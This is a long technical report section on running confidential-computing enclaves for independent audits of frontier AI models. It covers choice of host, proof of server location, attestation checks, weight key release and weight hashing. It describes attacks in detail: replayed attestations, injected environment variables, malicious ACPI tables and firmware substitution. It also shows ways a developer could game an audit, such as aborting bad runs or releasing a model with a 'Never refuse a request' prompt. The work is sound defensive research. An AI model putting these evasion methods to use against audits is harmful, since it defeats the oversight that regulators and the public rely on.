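The party that launches the enclave can still shut it down, and could use that power to influence the result. A developer who could tell that a test was going badly, perhaps from the length of the answers, might stop it, blame a technical fault and ask to start again. A regulator could keep restarting until it got an alarming score. The audit agreement should require a record of every run, including those that stopped early. The launching party also pays and would normally choose the cloud, region and machine type, so the other side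 should have a say in these choices.

Some companies, such as OVH and OpenMetal, rent out whole physical servers with Intel TDX. The customer can install its own hypervisor and use it for software attacks such as single-stepping, but can't open the case. A party that owns the machine can also open the case, so the claim is false for an owner. It is also misleading when one of the parties owns the cloud, as in the Gemini pilot, where Google owned both the model and the servers.

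### Five possible hosts

Developers will probably prefer their own data centres, because the weights then never leave the company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described an audit of this kind, in which the inspector can be confident that the tests ran properly and the developer can't see which tests they were. It estimated that this was one to four years away, and warned that it might need new chips because nobody knew how well current ones would resist an attack. The TEE.fail attack, published a few months later, suggested that they resist poorly. Hosting by the developer costs the regulator little, but it leaves the test questions and the score exposed to the company being tested.

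If the hardware is on the regulator's premises, the weights are at risk instead. The regulator would also need a secure room, staff and a server that probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting eight confidential GPUs for a year would cost about $250,000 at $3.60 per GPU-hour and $980,000 at $14. A regulator that tests models most weeks might save money by buying the server, but one that runs two audits a year would not.

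A commercial cloud costs the least to set up. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarking, suggested running the model in an enclave on Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon's AWS. Large cloud providers also guard their data centres well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's. An employee who wanted to tap a server's memory would have to bring the equipment inside, attach it while the server was running and return for the data, and several people would probably know about it.

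Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a cloud provider that attacked its own customers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain, so both sides can treat it as a disinterested third party. This argument is convincing for most customers, but less so for a frontier model, because the weights are unusually valuable and the provider may have a stake in the audit's result. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

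The type of enclave also affects how much the parties have to trust the cloud provider. *Attestable Audits* (2025) aims to run audits on untrusted infrastructure, but its prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro does not encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Amazon also signs the attestations. Nitro can still keep the developer and the auditor from seeing each other's secrets, but both have to trust Amazon.

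A third-party facility, such as a university computing centre or an accredited laboratory, might have no ties to either side. *TRUCE* describes an older version of this arrangement without an enclave, in which both sides trust the third party with their secrets. With an enclave, the facility would have to attack the machine to see those secrets. However, a small laboratory has less revenue to lose than a large cloud provider and may have weaker security. It also has to pay for its hardware between audits.

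Under joint physical custody, neither side could reach the machine alone. There seems to be little published work on how to arrange this for an audit. The closest design is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper about a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. For an audit, joint custody might work like this:

1. The two sides buy several identical servers and pick one at random, so that a supplier can't know which one to tamper with.
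2. Inspectors from both sides open it, check the memory modules for interposers and write down the identifiers of the chips.
3. They close the case with seals from both sides and put it in a cage with two locks. Each side has its own camera.
4. The developer brings the weights on an encrypted drive, so no copy crosses a network that someone might be recording.
5. After the test, both sides check the seals and watch as someone wipes or destroys the storage.

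Keeping one guard from each side there throughout the 200-hour audit estimated earlier would take 400 hours of staff time, plus the inspections. This is expensive for a routine test but fairly cheap compared with the value of a frontier model's weights. The inspections can't reveal whether someone stole the machine's keys before the sale, so both sides should still avoid chips with that weakness.

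| Host | Switch off | Watch traffic | Tamper physically | Who could give a secret order | Who is most at risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer's government | The auditor: its questions and an honest result | Low for the regulator, since the developer supplies the hardware |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | The regulator's government | The developer: its weights | High for one audit, lower for frequent use |
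| Commercial cloud | Yes; so can the customer who launched the enclave | Yes | Yes, but hard to do unnoticed | The governments of the cloud's home country and of the data centre's location | Both, but mainly the auditor if the cloud has ties to the developer | About $5,800–22,400 in rent for the 200-hour example |
| Third-party facility | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless inspectors attend | The government where the facility stands | Both | Rent plus a share of the fixed costs |
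| Joint custody | Either side, by withdrawing | Both sides, equally | Only by deceiving the other side's guards | The government where the site stands, or either side's own | The side with the less careful guards | Highest: hardware, a secure site and about 400 guard-hours |

Different developers may accept different hosts. To get as many developers as possible to take part, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three deployment topologies for its glass-box design, each of which distributes trust differently. It also recommends a pilot facility of limited scope. A regulator could also offer a choice of hosts, as long as developers can't choose the one that gives them control. For most audits, a cloud without a stake in the developer seems good enough. Joint custody is worth the trouble when the questions are themselves dangerous or when neither side trusts any available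 cloud.

### Proving who controls the machine

A remote party also needs evidence that the machine is where the host says it is. An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the building. Google, for example, publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines use. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that anyone could run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

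Flashbots uses "proof of cloud" as a general name for evidence that closes this gap. Its own method is Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work there, tested on Google Cloud. DCEA relies on a TPM, a small security chip on the server that records what software the server started with. On a rented physical server it works roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures the firmware, the hypervisor and other host software, and stores the results in the TPM.
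2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only if those measurements match an approved set. The cloud's certificate vouches for the TPM.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and gets back two signed reports, one from the virtual machine and one from the TPM. It checks that both contain the number, that the keys match and that the overlapping measurements agree.

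If an attacker runs the virtual machine in a basement and forwards the TPM's part of the exchange to a real cloud server, the virtual machine's report will name the wrong TPM key. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could put any TPM key into a forged report, so the defence would presumably depend on the approved software at the other end rejecting the attacker's requests. DCEA also gives the verifier some evidence about the hypervisor, which the other methods don't. But it requires the cloud to give customers access to its TPMs, and AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements that DCEA compares.

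Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a simpler way to show who owns a server. Each Intel server creates an identifier when it first starts, and the certificates that accompany its attestations contain this identifier. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs a statement of ownership that names the identifier. A verifier checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the certificates. Intel does not sign the statement, so it does not vouch for the ownership.

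A POE can go out of date. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) says that POEs last five years by default in Intel's software, although it recommends shorter periods. The format has no built-in way to cancel a POE early. As Flashbots points out, someone who steals a server and restarts it without a factory reset can still use its POE until it expires or the owner revokes it another way. A dishonest owner could also hand over a server without resetting it. Auditors can reduce the risk from theft by asking for a POE that the owner signed in the week of the test and that expires soon afterward.

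Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Its most useful feature for an audit is that any organisation can issue a certificate for a chip's unique identifier, and can revoke it without waiting for the chip maker. After inspecting a jointly held machine, the developer and the regulator could each certify the same chip, and accept results only from a chip with both certificates. TEE Anchor assumes that nobody inside the certifying organisation attacks the machine, so a certificate from the host alone would not protect anyone against the host. Speed hardly matters in an audit that lasts for days, but Sakurai presents it as an advantage over DCEA. The check added about 5 milliseconds to an Intel attestation, while DCEA's TPM reports take 300 to 550 milliseconds.

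The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that includes several blockchain projects, has people inspect a machine to confirm that a particular provider controls it, rather than taking the owner's word. The alliance then votes on whether to add the machine's chip to a shared register. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that inspecting every processor does not scale. That is a problem for a cloud with thousands of servers, but an audit may need only one server.

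| Method | Who signs | What the signature establishes | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The chip's attestation key and a TPM that the cloud has certified | The virtual machine is running on a server in the cloud's fleet, with approved host software in the bare-metal version | Whether the cloud tampers with the hardware | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Intel POE | The owner, or someone acting for it | A particular Intel server belongs to a named owner | Theft, and the state of the host's software | Intel has released tools; adoption by large clouds is unclear |
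| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | That organisation says it manages a particular chip | Attacks from inside the organisation | Public prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members of the alliance | Witnesses confirmed who controlled a particular machine | Changes after the inspection | Human inspections operate; automated checks were still plans in the latest account |

Intel's tools for POE are new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announces the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers, and Sakurai reports that Intel now ships POE with its attestation software. Google was reportedly working on its own way to tie TDX attestations to its servers, but had not said whether it would adopt POE.

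Some cloud providers sign evidence in their own formats. Microsoft's signature shows that a virtual machine is running in Azure, though the chip's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software, not the customer's operating system. Google signs tokens for Confidential Space, its service for running customers' programs in enclaves. AMD can also certify a signing key for a particular cloud provider. An audit could use one of these today if both sides trust the provider.

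The identifiers in POE and TEE Anchor belong to the processor, and DCEA's second report comes from the TPM. None of these alone shows that the GPU is in the same machine, so an attacker could still borrow another GPU's attestation, as in TEE.fail. Under joint custody, inspectors can look at the GPU and record its serial number.

### A European regulator on an American cloud

If the European AI Office tested an American developer's model on an American cloud and asked for a server in Frankfurt, it would at first have to trust the cloud provider about the server's location. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, notes that customers have no other source of truth about this. A POE would not help, because it gives the owner's name but no address. The Proof of Cloud Alliance does record physical locations, and the AI Office could also send someone to check the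 location in person.

A server in Frankfurt would still belong to an American company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns about national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell its customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The letters cover records such as a customer's name and billing details, but not the contents of the customer's data, so the article goes too far in suggesting that one would probably obtain everything the cloud has. Other American orders can reach contents and can also require secrecy, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 they can apply to data that an American company keeps abroad.

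With an enclave, the cloud provider has much less to hand over. It could reveal that the AI Office had rented eight GPUs for nine days and how much data went in and out, and perhaps supply an encrypted copy of the traffic. To get the questions, it would have to help attack the enclave, for example by tapping the memory or supplying altered start-up software. Forcing a company to attack its own customer is a much bigger legal step than forcing it to hand over records, and the article cites no law that would allow it. The article also suggests that a government could get a chip's secret keys from Intel or AMD, but calls this speculative. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on these systems at Google, as saying that confidential computing is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That describes the protection here reasonably well, since the questions would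 be hard to get but a determined government might still get them.

If an American cloud provider hosts the enclave, an American government order to that provider is a greater risk to the AI Office than to the developer. The government can approach the developer directly about the weights, so it hardly needs the provider's help to get them, but the provider might be its easiest route to a secret European test. If a European company owns the server, the developer would be at greater risk, because a European government could pressure the company to get the weights.

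The AI Office could use the American cloud for questions it would not mind the American government seeing. For more sensitive questions, such as cyberattack tests that draw on European intelligence, it could propose a European facility and invite the developer to guard the machine jointly. The host's government could still give the host an order, but the host would have to carry it out in front of the developer's guards.

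### Whether more hosts would help

The two sides could also run the same audit with several hosts in different countries. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains, this makes it harder to falsify the result but easier to steal the secrets. A single honest host will expose a false result because its score will differ from the others. However, every host receives the weights and the questions, so any dishonest host can leak them.

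If each of n hosts has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all are dishonest is 0.05<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>.

| Number of hosts | All dishonest, so a false result could pass | At least one dishonest, so secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real hosts are not fully independent. If all three use the same Intel processor, one new attack could affect them all. Differing results don't show which host is lying, and even honest runs can differ slightly because a model's output may be partly random. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how large a difference to accept.

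An auditor can get much of the benefit of using several hosts without giving every question to each of them. It could run the whole test with one host, then repeat a small random sample of the questions with another. The first host would not know beforehand which answers the auditor would check. The second host would see only the sampled questions, but it would still need all the weights, so most of the extra risk falls on the developer.

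Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that splits secrets among hosts so that no single host can read them, would reduce that risk. But it is currently impractical for a large model because it would slow the test and require the hosts to exchange far more data. When a leak of the weights would do more harm than a wrong score, the audit should use one well-guarded host, and the auditor can spend the money saved on better inspections.

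## Verifying that the agreed audit code is what runs

Before sending any secrets to the machine, the developer and the auditor each need evidence that the machine is running the software they agreed on. The chip can only report a hash of the software, so someone has to know before the enclave starts what the hash should be and what the software that produces it does.

### From source code to an open channel

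The steps below follow Asad and colleagues' description of AMD's SEV-SNP and Trask and colleagues' advice on building the software. Intel TDX has much the same steps under different names.

1. The two sides agree on the exact source code of everything that will run in the confidential virtual machine, including its firmware, kernel, drivers, libraries and settings.
2. Each side builds the software separately, and they check that they have identical files.
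3. Each side computes the reference value from those files.
4. One of them starts the enclave, which creates a fresh pair of keys.
5. The auditor sends the enclave a new random number.
6. The enclave asks the chip for an attestation. The signed report includes a hash of the random number and the enclave's public key.
7. The auditor checks that the signature leads back to AMD through a chain of certificates, and that AMD has not revoked any of them.
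8. The auditor checks the firmware versions against the agreed minimum.
9. The auditor compares the measurement with the reference value and checks the other settings in the report. Debug mode, for example, must be off.
10. The auditor opens an encrypted connection using the public key from the report, and sends the questions.

The developer goes through steps 5 to 9 with its own random number before it sends the weights over the same kind of connection, so neither side has to take the other's word that the enclave passed.

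Step 2 needs a reproducible build, which ordinary software often lacks. A timestamp inside a file, a library whose version nobody fixed, or a compiler that arranges its output differently each time will change the hash, even though the program does the same thing.

For step 3, a tool such as sev-snp-measure imitates what the chip does at launch. The chip loads the starting contents of memory one small page at a time and updates a running hash after each page:

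D<sub>i</sub> = H(D<sub>i−1</sub>, H(page<sub>i</sub>), address<sub>i</sub>, type<sub>i</sub>, permissions<sub>i</sub>)

The final D is the measurement. Each value of D depends on the previous one, so the same pages in a different order or at different addresses give a different measurement.

The measured pages hold only the virtual firmware, the kernel, a small set of start-up files, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. The main file system, which contains the model server and the test program, is loaded later. The builder can extend the measurement to it by including a hash of the file system in the measured part and having the kernel check every block it reads from the disk against that hash. A few measured bytes can then cover many gigabytes, but only if the builder has set up both the hash and the checks.

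In step 7, the auditor should already have its own copy of AMD's root certificate. An auditor that downloaded the certificate each time might receive a fake one and a matching fake chain.

AMD also offers an optional check at launch. One party signs the expected measurement beforehand, and the chip will not start any image whose measurement differs. Without this check, a wrong image can run until somebody reads the report, though that does little harm if nobody has sent it any secrets yet.

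### The same checks for the GPU

The developer and the auditor usually rely on software inside the confidential virtual machine to check the GPU's attestation. The measurement covers that software, so both sides can read in advance how it performs the check.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarises WhatsApp messages on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s, inside enclaves meant to keep Meta from reading them. Meta downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver. The host passes these values to the virtual machine as it starts, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report against them. It accepts only the firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres, and it shuts down if any check fails.

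An audit would need to complete the same steps, using a random number that the virtual machine generates for the GPU, before any secrets cross the encrypted channel between the two. Since the reference values arrive through the host, the software must also confirm that they come from NVIDIA. These checks do not help if the virtual machine is a fake with a stolen signing key, as in TEE.fail, so the processor's report has to pass first.

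The remote party also needs the result of the GPU check. Gloria Z describes Tinfoil's solution, in which a small program in the measured image runs first, collects the GPUs' reports and adds the result to the report that the processor signs.

### A worked example

In this example, the agreed software has the reference value 8F2A, both sides require firmware version 27, and the auditor has just sent the random number 5D19. These values are simplified. Real measurements are 48 bytes long, AMD's firmware version consists of four or five numbers, each with its own minimum, and the random number sits inside a hash that the auditor recomputes. A good report matches every value in the second column. The other columns show three ways an attacker might try to pass.

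| Field | What the auditor expects | Replayed report | Outdated firmware | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 8F2A | 8F2A | 8F2A | 8F2A |
| Random number | 5D19 | **31C7** | 5D19 | 5D19 |
| Firmware version in the report | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Firmware version in AMD's certificate | 27 | 27 | **24** | 27 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off | Off |

An auditor who compares only measurements would accept all three, and the changed setting does not appear in any field. WhatsApp's system had all three weaknesses until a few months before its launch.

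### What the WhatsApp audit found

In early 2025, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws in WhatsApp Private Processing. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, report 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, found in 12 engineer-weeks. Meta fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and gave its reasons for leaving eight minor ones open.

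WhatsApp's client did not send a random number, so it would have accepted the same attestation report repeatedly. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer at Meta who buys an AMD server, runs the genuine WhatsApp software on it in a private laboratory, and extracts the enclave's private key by tampering with the memory. The engineer could then present the old report from an ordinary computer inside Meta's network and keep reading users' messages without repeating the attack. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report.

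**The outdated firmware.** The client did check the firmware version, but it used the number in the report. The chip's firmware writes that number, so an attacker who controls old firmware can make it write any number at all. AMD's certificate for the signing key also contains a version, which the firmware cannot change. Meta's client now compares the two. (On AMD's Milan chips even this fails, because Shen and Qin can derive the signing key for any version.)

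When WhatsApp's enclave started, it read settings from a disk that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. On Linux, one such variable makes a program load an extra library. A host could have put its own code on the disk, set the variable to load it, and run it inside the enclave with full privileges, while the attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts the characters that these values may contain and rejects the dangerous variable by name.

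In an audit, a setting as minor as the address for error messages could send the test questions to the host. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends that an enclave either measure every piece of data it loads or treat it as hostile. The rule is good, but applying it takes patience because somebody has to list everything the enclave accepts from outside. Gloria Z thinks overlooked inputs are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

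Another finding that matters to an audit is that the model servers did not verify the GPU's attestation, although Meta's white paper now describes that check. The client also accepted a report from any AMD chip, even though people have published signing keys extracted from some AMD processors and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. An audit can avoid the second problem by accepting reports only from the agreed chip, as long as the verifier reads the chip's identity from AMD's certificate instead of the report.

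A measurement can also cover the whole operating system but miss the audit program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from the company's own platform, which starts customers' programs in containers after the virtual machine has launched. Two machines with the same system image give the same measurement whichever containers they run. An auditor on such a platform could see a matching measurement even if the enclave ran a different test from the one agreed. To detect this, the measured software would have to hash each container as it starts and include the hash in the signed report.

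### Start-up tables from the host

In a virtual machine, the operating system usually finds out what hardware it is running on by reading ACPI tables, which the host prepares. Some of these tables contain small programs that the kernel runs during start-up, and those programs can read and write any address in memory. In a confidential virtual machine, that includes the encrypted memory, because the kernel is inside the enclave.

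Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *BadAML*, used such a program to insert their own code into Linux and Windows confidential virtual machines. The attestation did not change, because the chip had measured the original software but not the tables. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in one brand of processor. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's enclaves were also vulnerable to it.

One defence is to measure the tables and compare the result with a reference value. The tables vary with each virtual machine's memory, processors and devices, so someone has to supply a reference value for each configuration. Intel's TDX firmware can record the tables, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google signs no reference values for them, so its customers have nothing to compare the measurements with. Meta solved the problem with its own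 bootloader, which checks the tables' signatures.

The other defence is a sandbox in the kernel, which lets these programs access only memory that the enclave already shares with the host. Takekoshi and colleagues showed that their sandbox worked on 18 kinds of cloud virtual machine. In *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, Meyer (2026) carried out the attack on Contrast, an enclave product he works on, and then blocked it with a sandbox. A proposed patch, Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), would add a similar block to Linux itself.

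The sandbox seems the better choice for an audit. It is part of the kernel, which the developer and the auditor choose and measure themselves, so they don't have to wait for a cloud provider to publish anything.

### When nobody can rebuild the software

A matching hash means little unless someone has read the source code and confirmed that it produces the same file.

Hess and colleagues describe a weakness in WhatsApp's enclave that could let malicious code run under an approved measurement. The enclave's image included virtual firmware that Meta staff compiled by hand and kept in internal storage. This firmware checks the kernel and start-up files against stored 32-byte hashes. A dishonest developer could swap in a version that compared only the first 4 bytes. It would behave normally in every test, and Meta would approve the new image and publish its hash. The developer would then need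 a malicious start-up file whose hash began with the same 4 bytes as the stored one. About one file in 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4.3 billion, would match, and a computer can find one by making trivial changes to the malicious file and hashing each version. The enclave would start with the malicious file, and its measurement would still match the published value.

Nobody is known to have done this. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records of where each file came from, but outsiders still could not rebuild the complete image when Trail of Bits finished its review.

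The large clouds have the same weakness in the layer beneath the customer's software. Google signs the measurement of its published firmware but does not release the source code. Customers can therefore confirm that they have Google's firmware, but they would have to reverse engineer it to learn what it does. Microsoft has published the source of the software layer that the chip measures on Azure, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from that source.

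The Gemini pilot had a milder form of this problem. It used Google's Confidential Space, whose operating system has open source code and published reference values. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds, because the build process requires Google's private signing keys.

Cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft also offer verification services, which examine the chip's report and issue a signed token if it passes. This saves the customer a lot of work, but the customer then checks the cloud company's signature instead of the chip's. Trask and colleagues recommend that participants each verify the report themselves, without a central service. Their own pilot relied on Google to sign and verify the attestation, and they list this as something to improve.

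*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that one insider with the right privileges might be able to tamper quietly with the firmware build or the start-up tables, whereas a physical attack is hard to hide. This matters even to customers who already trust the cloud company not to tap the server's memory. If the cloud company has a stake in the developer, the two sides should rent a physical server instead and supply virtual firmware that they have both built.

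### Failures in attested AI services

Several companies now sell access to AI models inside attested enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews the problems that some of them had in November 2026.

The security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. According to Miller, however, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker came in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. An outside developer had already reported similar problems with software left in bypass mode.

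An attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's service between 6 and 8 November. NEAR used SGLang, a common program for serving models, which has an administrative function for updating a model's weights. That function can run code contained in the data it receives, so it is supposed to require a password, but NEAR had never set one. A bug in NEAR's own proxy also let the attacker's request reach this function from outside.

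The third case is a design flaw in Venice, a company that resells access to other companies' enclaves. A researcher called KTibow reported it. Venice's customers encrypt their prompts for the enclave, and the enclave encrypts its answer with a key sent unencrypted alongside the prompt. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of each request, so an insider could substitute a different key and read the answers. Miller does not report that anyone did.

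| Service | What failed | Did the enclave hardware fail? | Could attestation have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | Staff left a server in bypass mode, and an attacker breached a dashboard | No, the server was not using its protection | Probably, if the client had refused any server without a valid report |
| NEAR AI | Vulnerable software and a missing password inside the enclave | No | Only to someone who had also found the flaws in the attested software |
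| Venice | The answer key travelled outside the encryption | No | No, the enclave would have run the expected code |

None of the three cases involved broken memory encryption or a forged attestation. This is mildly reassuring about the hardware, but three cases are too few to show that nobody attacks it.

The reviewers' record is more worrying. The company teemoon had examined every NEAR AI image since July. It noted the missing password in August and, in September, that the proxy was the only barrier, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Four volunteer reviews of the Venice code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem with the key. Miller knows of no rewards for reporting flaws in these services and of only one professional audit of their underlying software, a 2025 review of Phala's dstack toolkit.

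An audit enclave should be easier to get right than a public service, because it has no resellers or public users and doesn't need to update weights while the model runs. It would probably use the same serving software, though, since SGLang and vLLM are the usual choices. The two sides should remove administrative functions before they build the image, rather than rely on a password that somebody could forget to set. They should also pay for a professional review, because a program that runs for one week will attract far fewer volunteer reviewers than a public service, and volunteers missed problems even in public services.

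### Rebuilders, small images and public logs

Independent rebuilders can check whether an unexplained hash comes from the agreed source. Anyone who builds that source should get the same hash, so one honest rebuilder who publishes a different result is enough to expose a substituted file. In an audit, each side can do this for itself, except for code that the other side keeps secret. Rebuilding can't verify the chip maker's closed firmware, and it doesn't find flaws in the source. For example, everyone who rebuilt NEAR AI's software would have reproduced the same flaw, a missing password.

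Gloria Z writes that when a fully reproducible build is too difficult, a common substitute is to have a build service such as GitHub Actions compile the software and sign a statement of which source code it used. Both sides then have to trust the service, which could be awkward in an audit of an OpenAI model, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.

A minimal system image contains only the kernel, a start-up program and the audit software. It has no remote login, command shell or tool for installing packages, so reviewers have less to read and an intruder has less to use. It still needs a kernel because the GPU driver depends on one, and the BadAML attack works through the kernel. Hess and colleagues therefore advise also removing kernel modules that the enclave doesn't need.

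A transparency log records the hash of every approved image. Cloudflare maintains the log for WhatsApp, according to NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the system. WhatsApp's client checks that the enclave's measurement appears in the log before it connects, so Meta can't give one user a doctored version without leaving a public trace. Apple runs a similar log for its private AI service.

A log entry shows that a company published an image, but somebody still has to examine it. Hess and colleagues describe the goal as "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may get in as long as someone is likely to find it later. The risk of discovery can deter a company that wants to run a service for years. It protects an audit much less, because the weights and questions may have leaked months before a researcher finds the backdoor. The log also has to be accurate and complete. Hess and colleagues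 found three flaws that would have kept researchers from listing every image that handled users' data. Meta fixed all three, but Hess and colleagues noted that the scheme still relied on a single honest party to keep the log.

Both sides of an audit already know which hash they approved, so they need a log mainly for later disputes and for outsiders. Publishing the hash before the test would stop either side from claiming afterwards that it had agreed to different software, and would reveal nothing about the code.

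Trail of Bits adds that testers could have caught many of WhatsApp's flaws by deliberately making components misbehave. An audit team can do this with little effort, using dummy weights and dummy questions. It can present the verifier with last week's attestation report, then with one whose certificate shows an old firmware version, and confirm that the verifier rejects both. The team can also look for unmeasured settings by changing the host's inputs one at a time and restarting the enclave after each change. If the enclave accepts a change and the measurement stays the same, reviewers need to find out what that input can do before anyone sends real weights.

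## Loading the weights and tying the result to the released model

Once the enclave passes its checks, the developer must load hundreds of gigabytes of weights into it without exposing them on the way, which encryption handles fairly well. It is much harder to show the auditor that these are the weights the public will use, because the public version can change the day after the audit.

### Releasing the key only to the right enclave

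The developer can upload an encrypted copy of the weights in advance and hold back the key until the attestation passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to do this. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) In an audit, it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves a separate key service.
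2. The developer puts the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, and the enclave copies them in.
3. The enclave sends the key service the encrypted data key and an attestation that contains a fresh public key.
4. The key service checks the attestation, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

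NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure, which also withholds the key if the GPU is in an unapproved state.

The security of the weights depends largely on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without an enclave. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids these risks, but the developer then has to write the attestation checks itself and get them right. The service could also run inside the enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere else, but some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

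For a single audit, the developer's own machine seems the best place to run the service that supplies the decryption key. The enclave needs the key only when it loads the weights, so the developer can keep the service offline the rest of the time.

The developer should also withdraw the enclave's permission to receive the key after the test. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that otherwise an attacker who learns of a flaw in the old enclave software could restart it and request the key. Someone might also store the encrypted weights for years in the hope that the key leaks, which is another reason to use a fresh key for each audit.

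### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for this kind of key release. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

Under the specification, the enclave must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and must stop and wipe the key if the authorisation lapses. This is useful for a developer whose model runs on a customer's machines, but in an audit it would let the developer end a test that was going badly. The two sides should agree in advance on an authorisation that lasts the whole test.

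OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. However, Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 checks tests the protocol's logic but skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

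OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges these limits in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. In his run, the software released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. He calls the 91 checks a self-test, "not independent certification". Even a complete implementation would not stop an attacker with a stolen attestation key.

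### What a hash of the weights shows

Key release protects the developer. The developer can also protect the auditor by committing to one set of weights before the test. To do this, it computes a hash, h, of the complete set of weight files and publishes it. The enclave hashes the weights after decrypting them, stops if the hash differs from h, and includes h in the signed audit result.

Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash, so the developer can't later present other weights as the audited ones. Publishing the hash h doesn't expose the weights, because there are far too many possible models for anyone to guess the right one.

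The enclave has to hash everything that the model server loads. If the hash leaves out an adapter (a small file of extra weights that modifies the model), the developer could change the model's behaviour without changing the hash. The two sides also need to agree on a file format, since saving identical weights in a different format changes the hash.

A matching hash does not show which product the weights belong to. A developer could commit to an unusually well-behaved model, load that model, and get a match. In the Gemini pilot, Google streamed the weights into the enclave, but Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that they matched the publicly served model.

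### When the hash is true but irrelevant

Suppose an enclave signs the statement "model 3FA9 answered 12 of 1,000 dangerous requests" (the numbers are invented). The developer then considers three possible releases, each based on the audited model.

| Version | Hash of the weights | System prompt | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 3FA9 | Original | 12 |
| Compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8 | B07D | Original | 15 |
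| Fine-tuned to refuse less often | 61E2 | Original | 140 |
| Audited weights with new instructions | 3FA9 | "Never refuse a request" | 210 |

The signed statement remains true whichever version the developer releases, but it describes only the version in the first row. Comparing hashes would not help much. The compressed version fails to match even though it is nearly harmless, the fine-tuned version, which is not, also fails, and the worst version matches exactly. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't compare hashes anyway, because they never see one.

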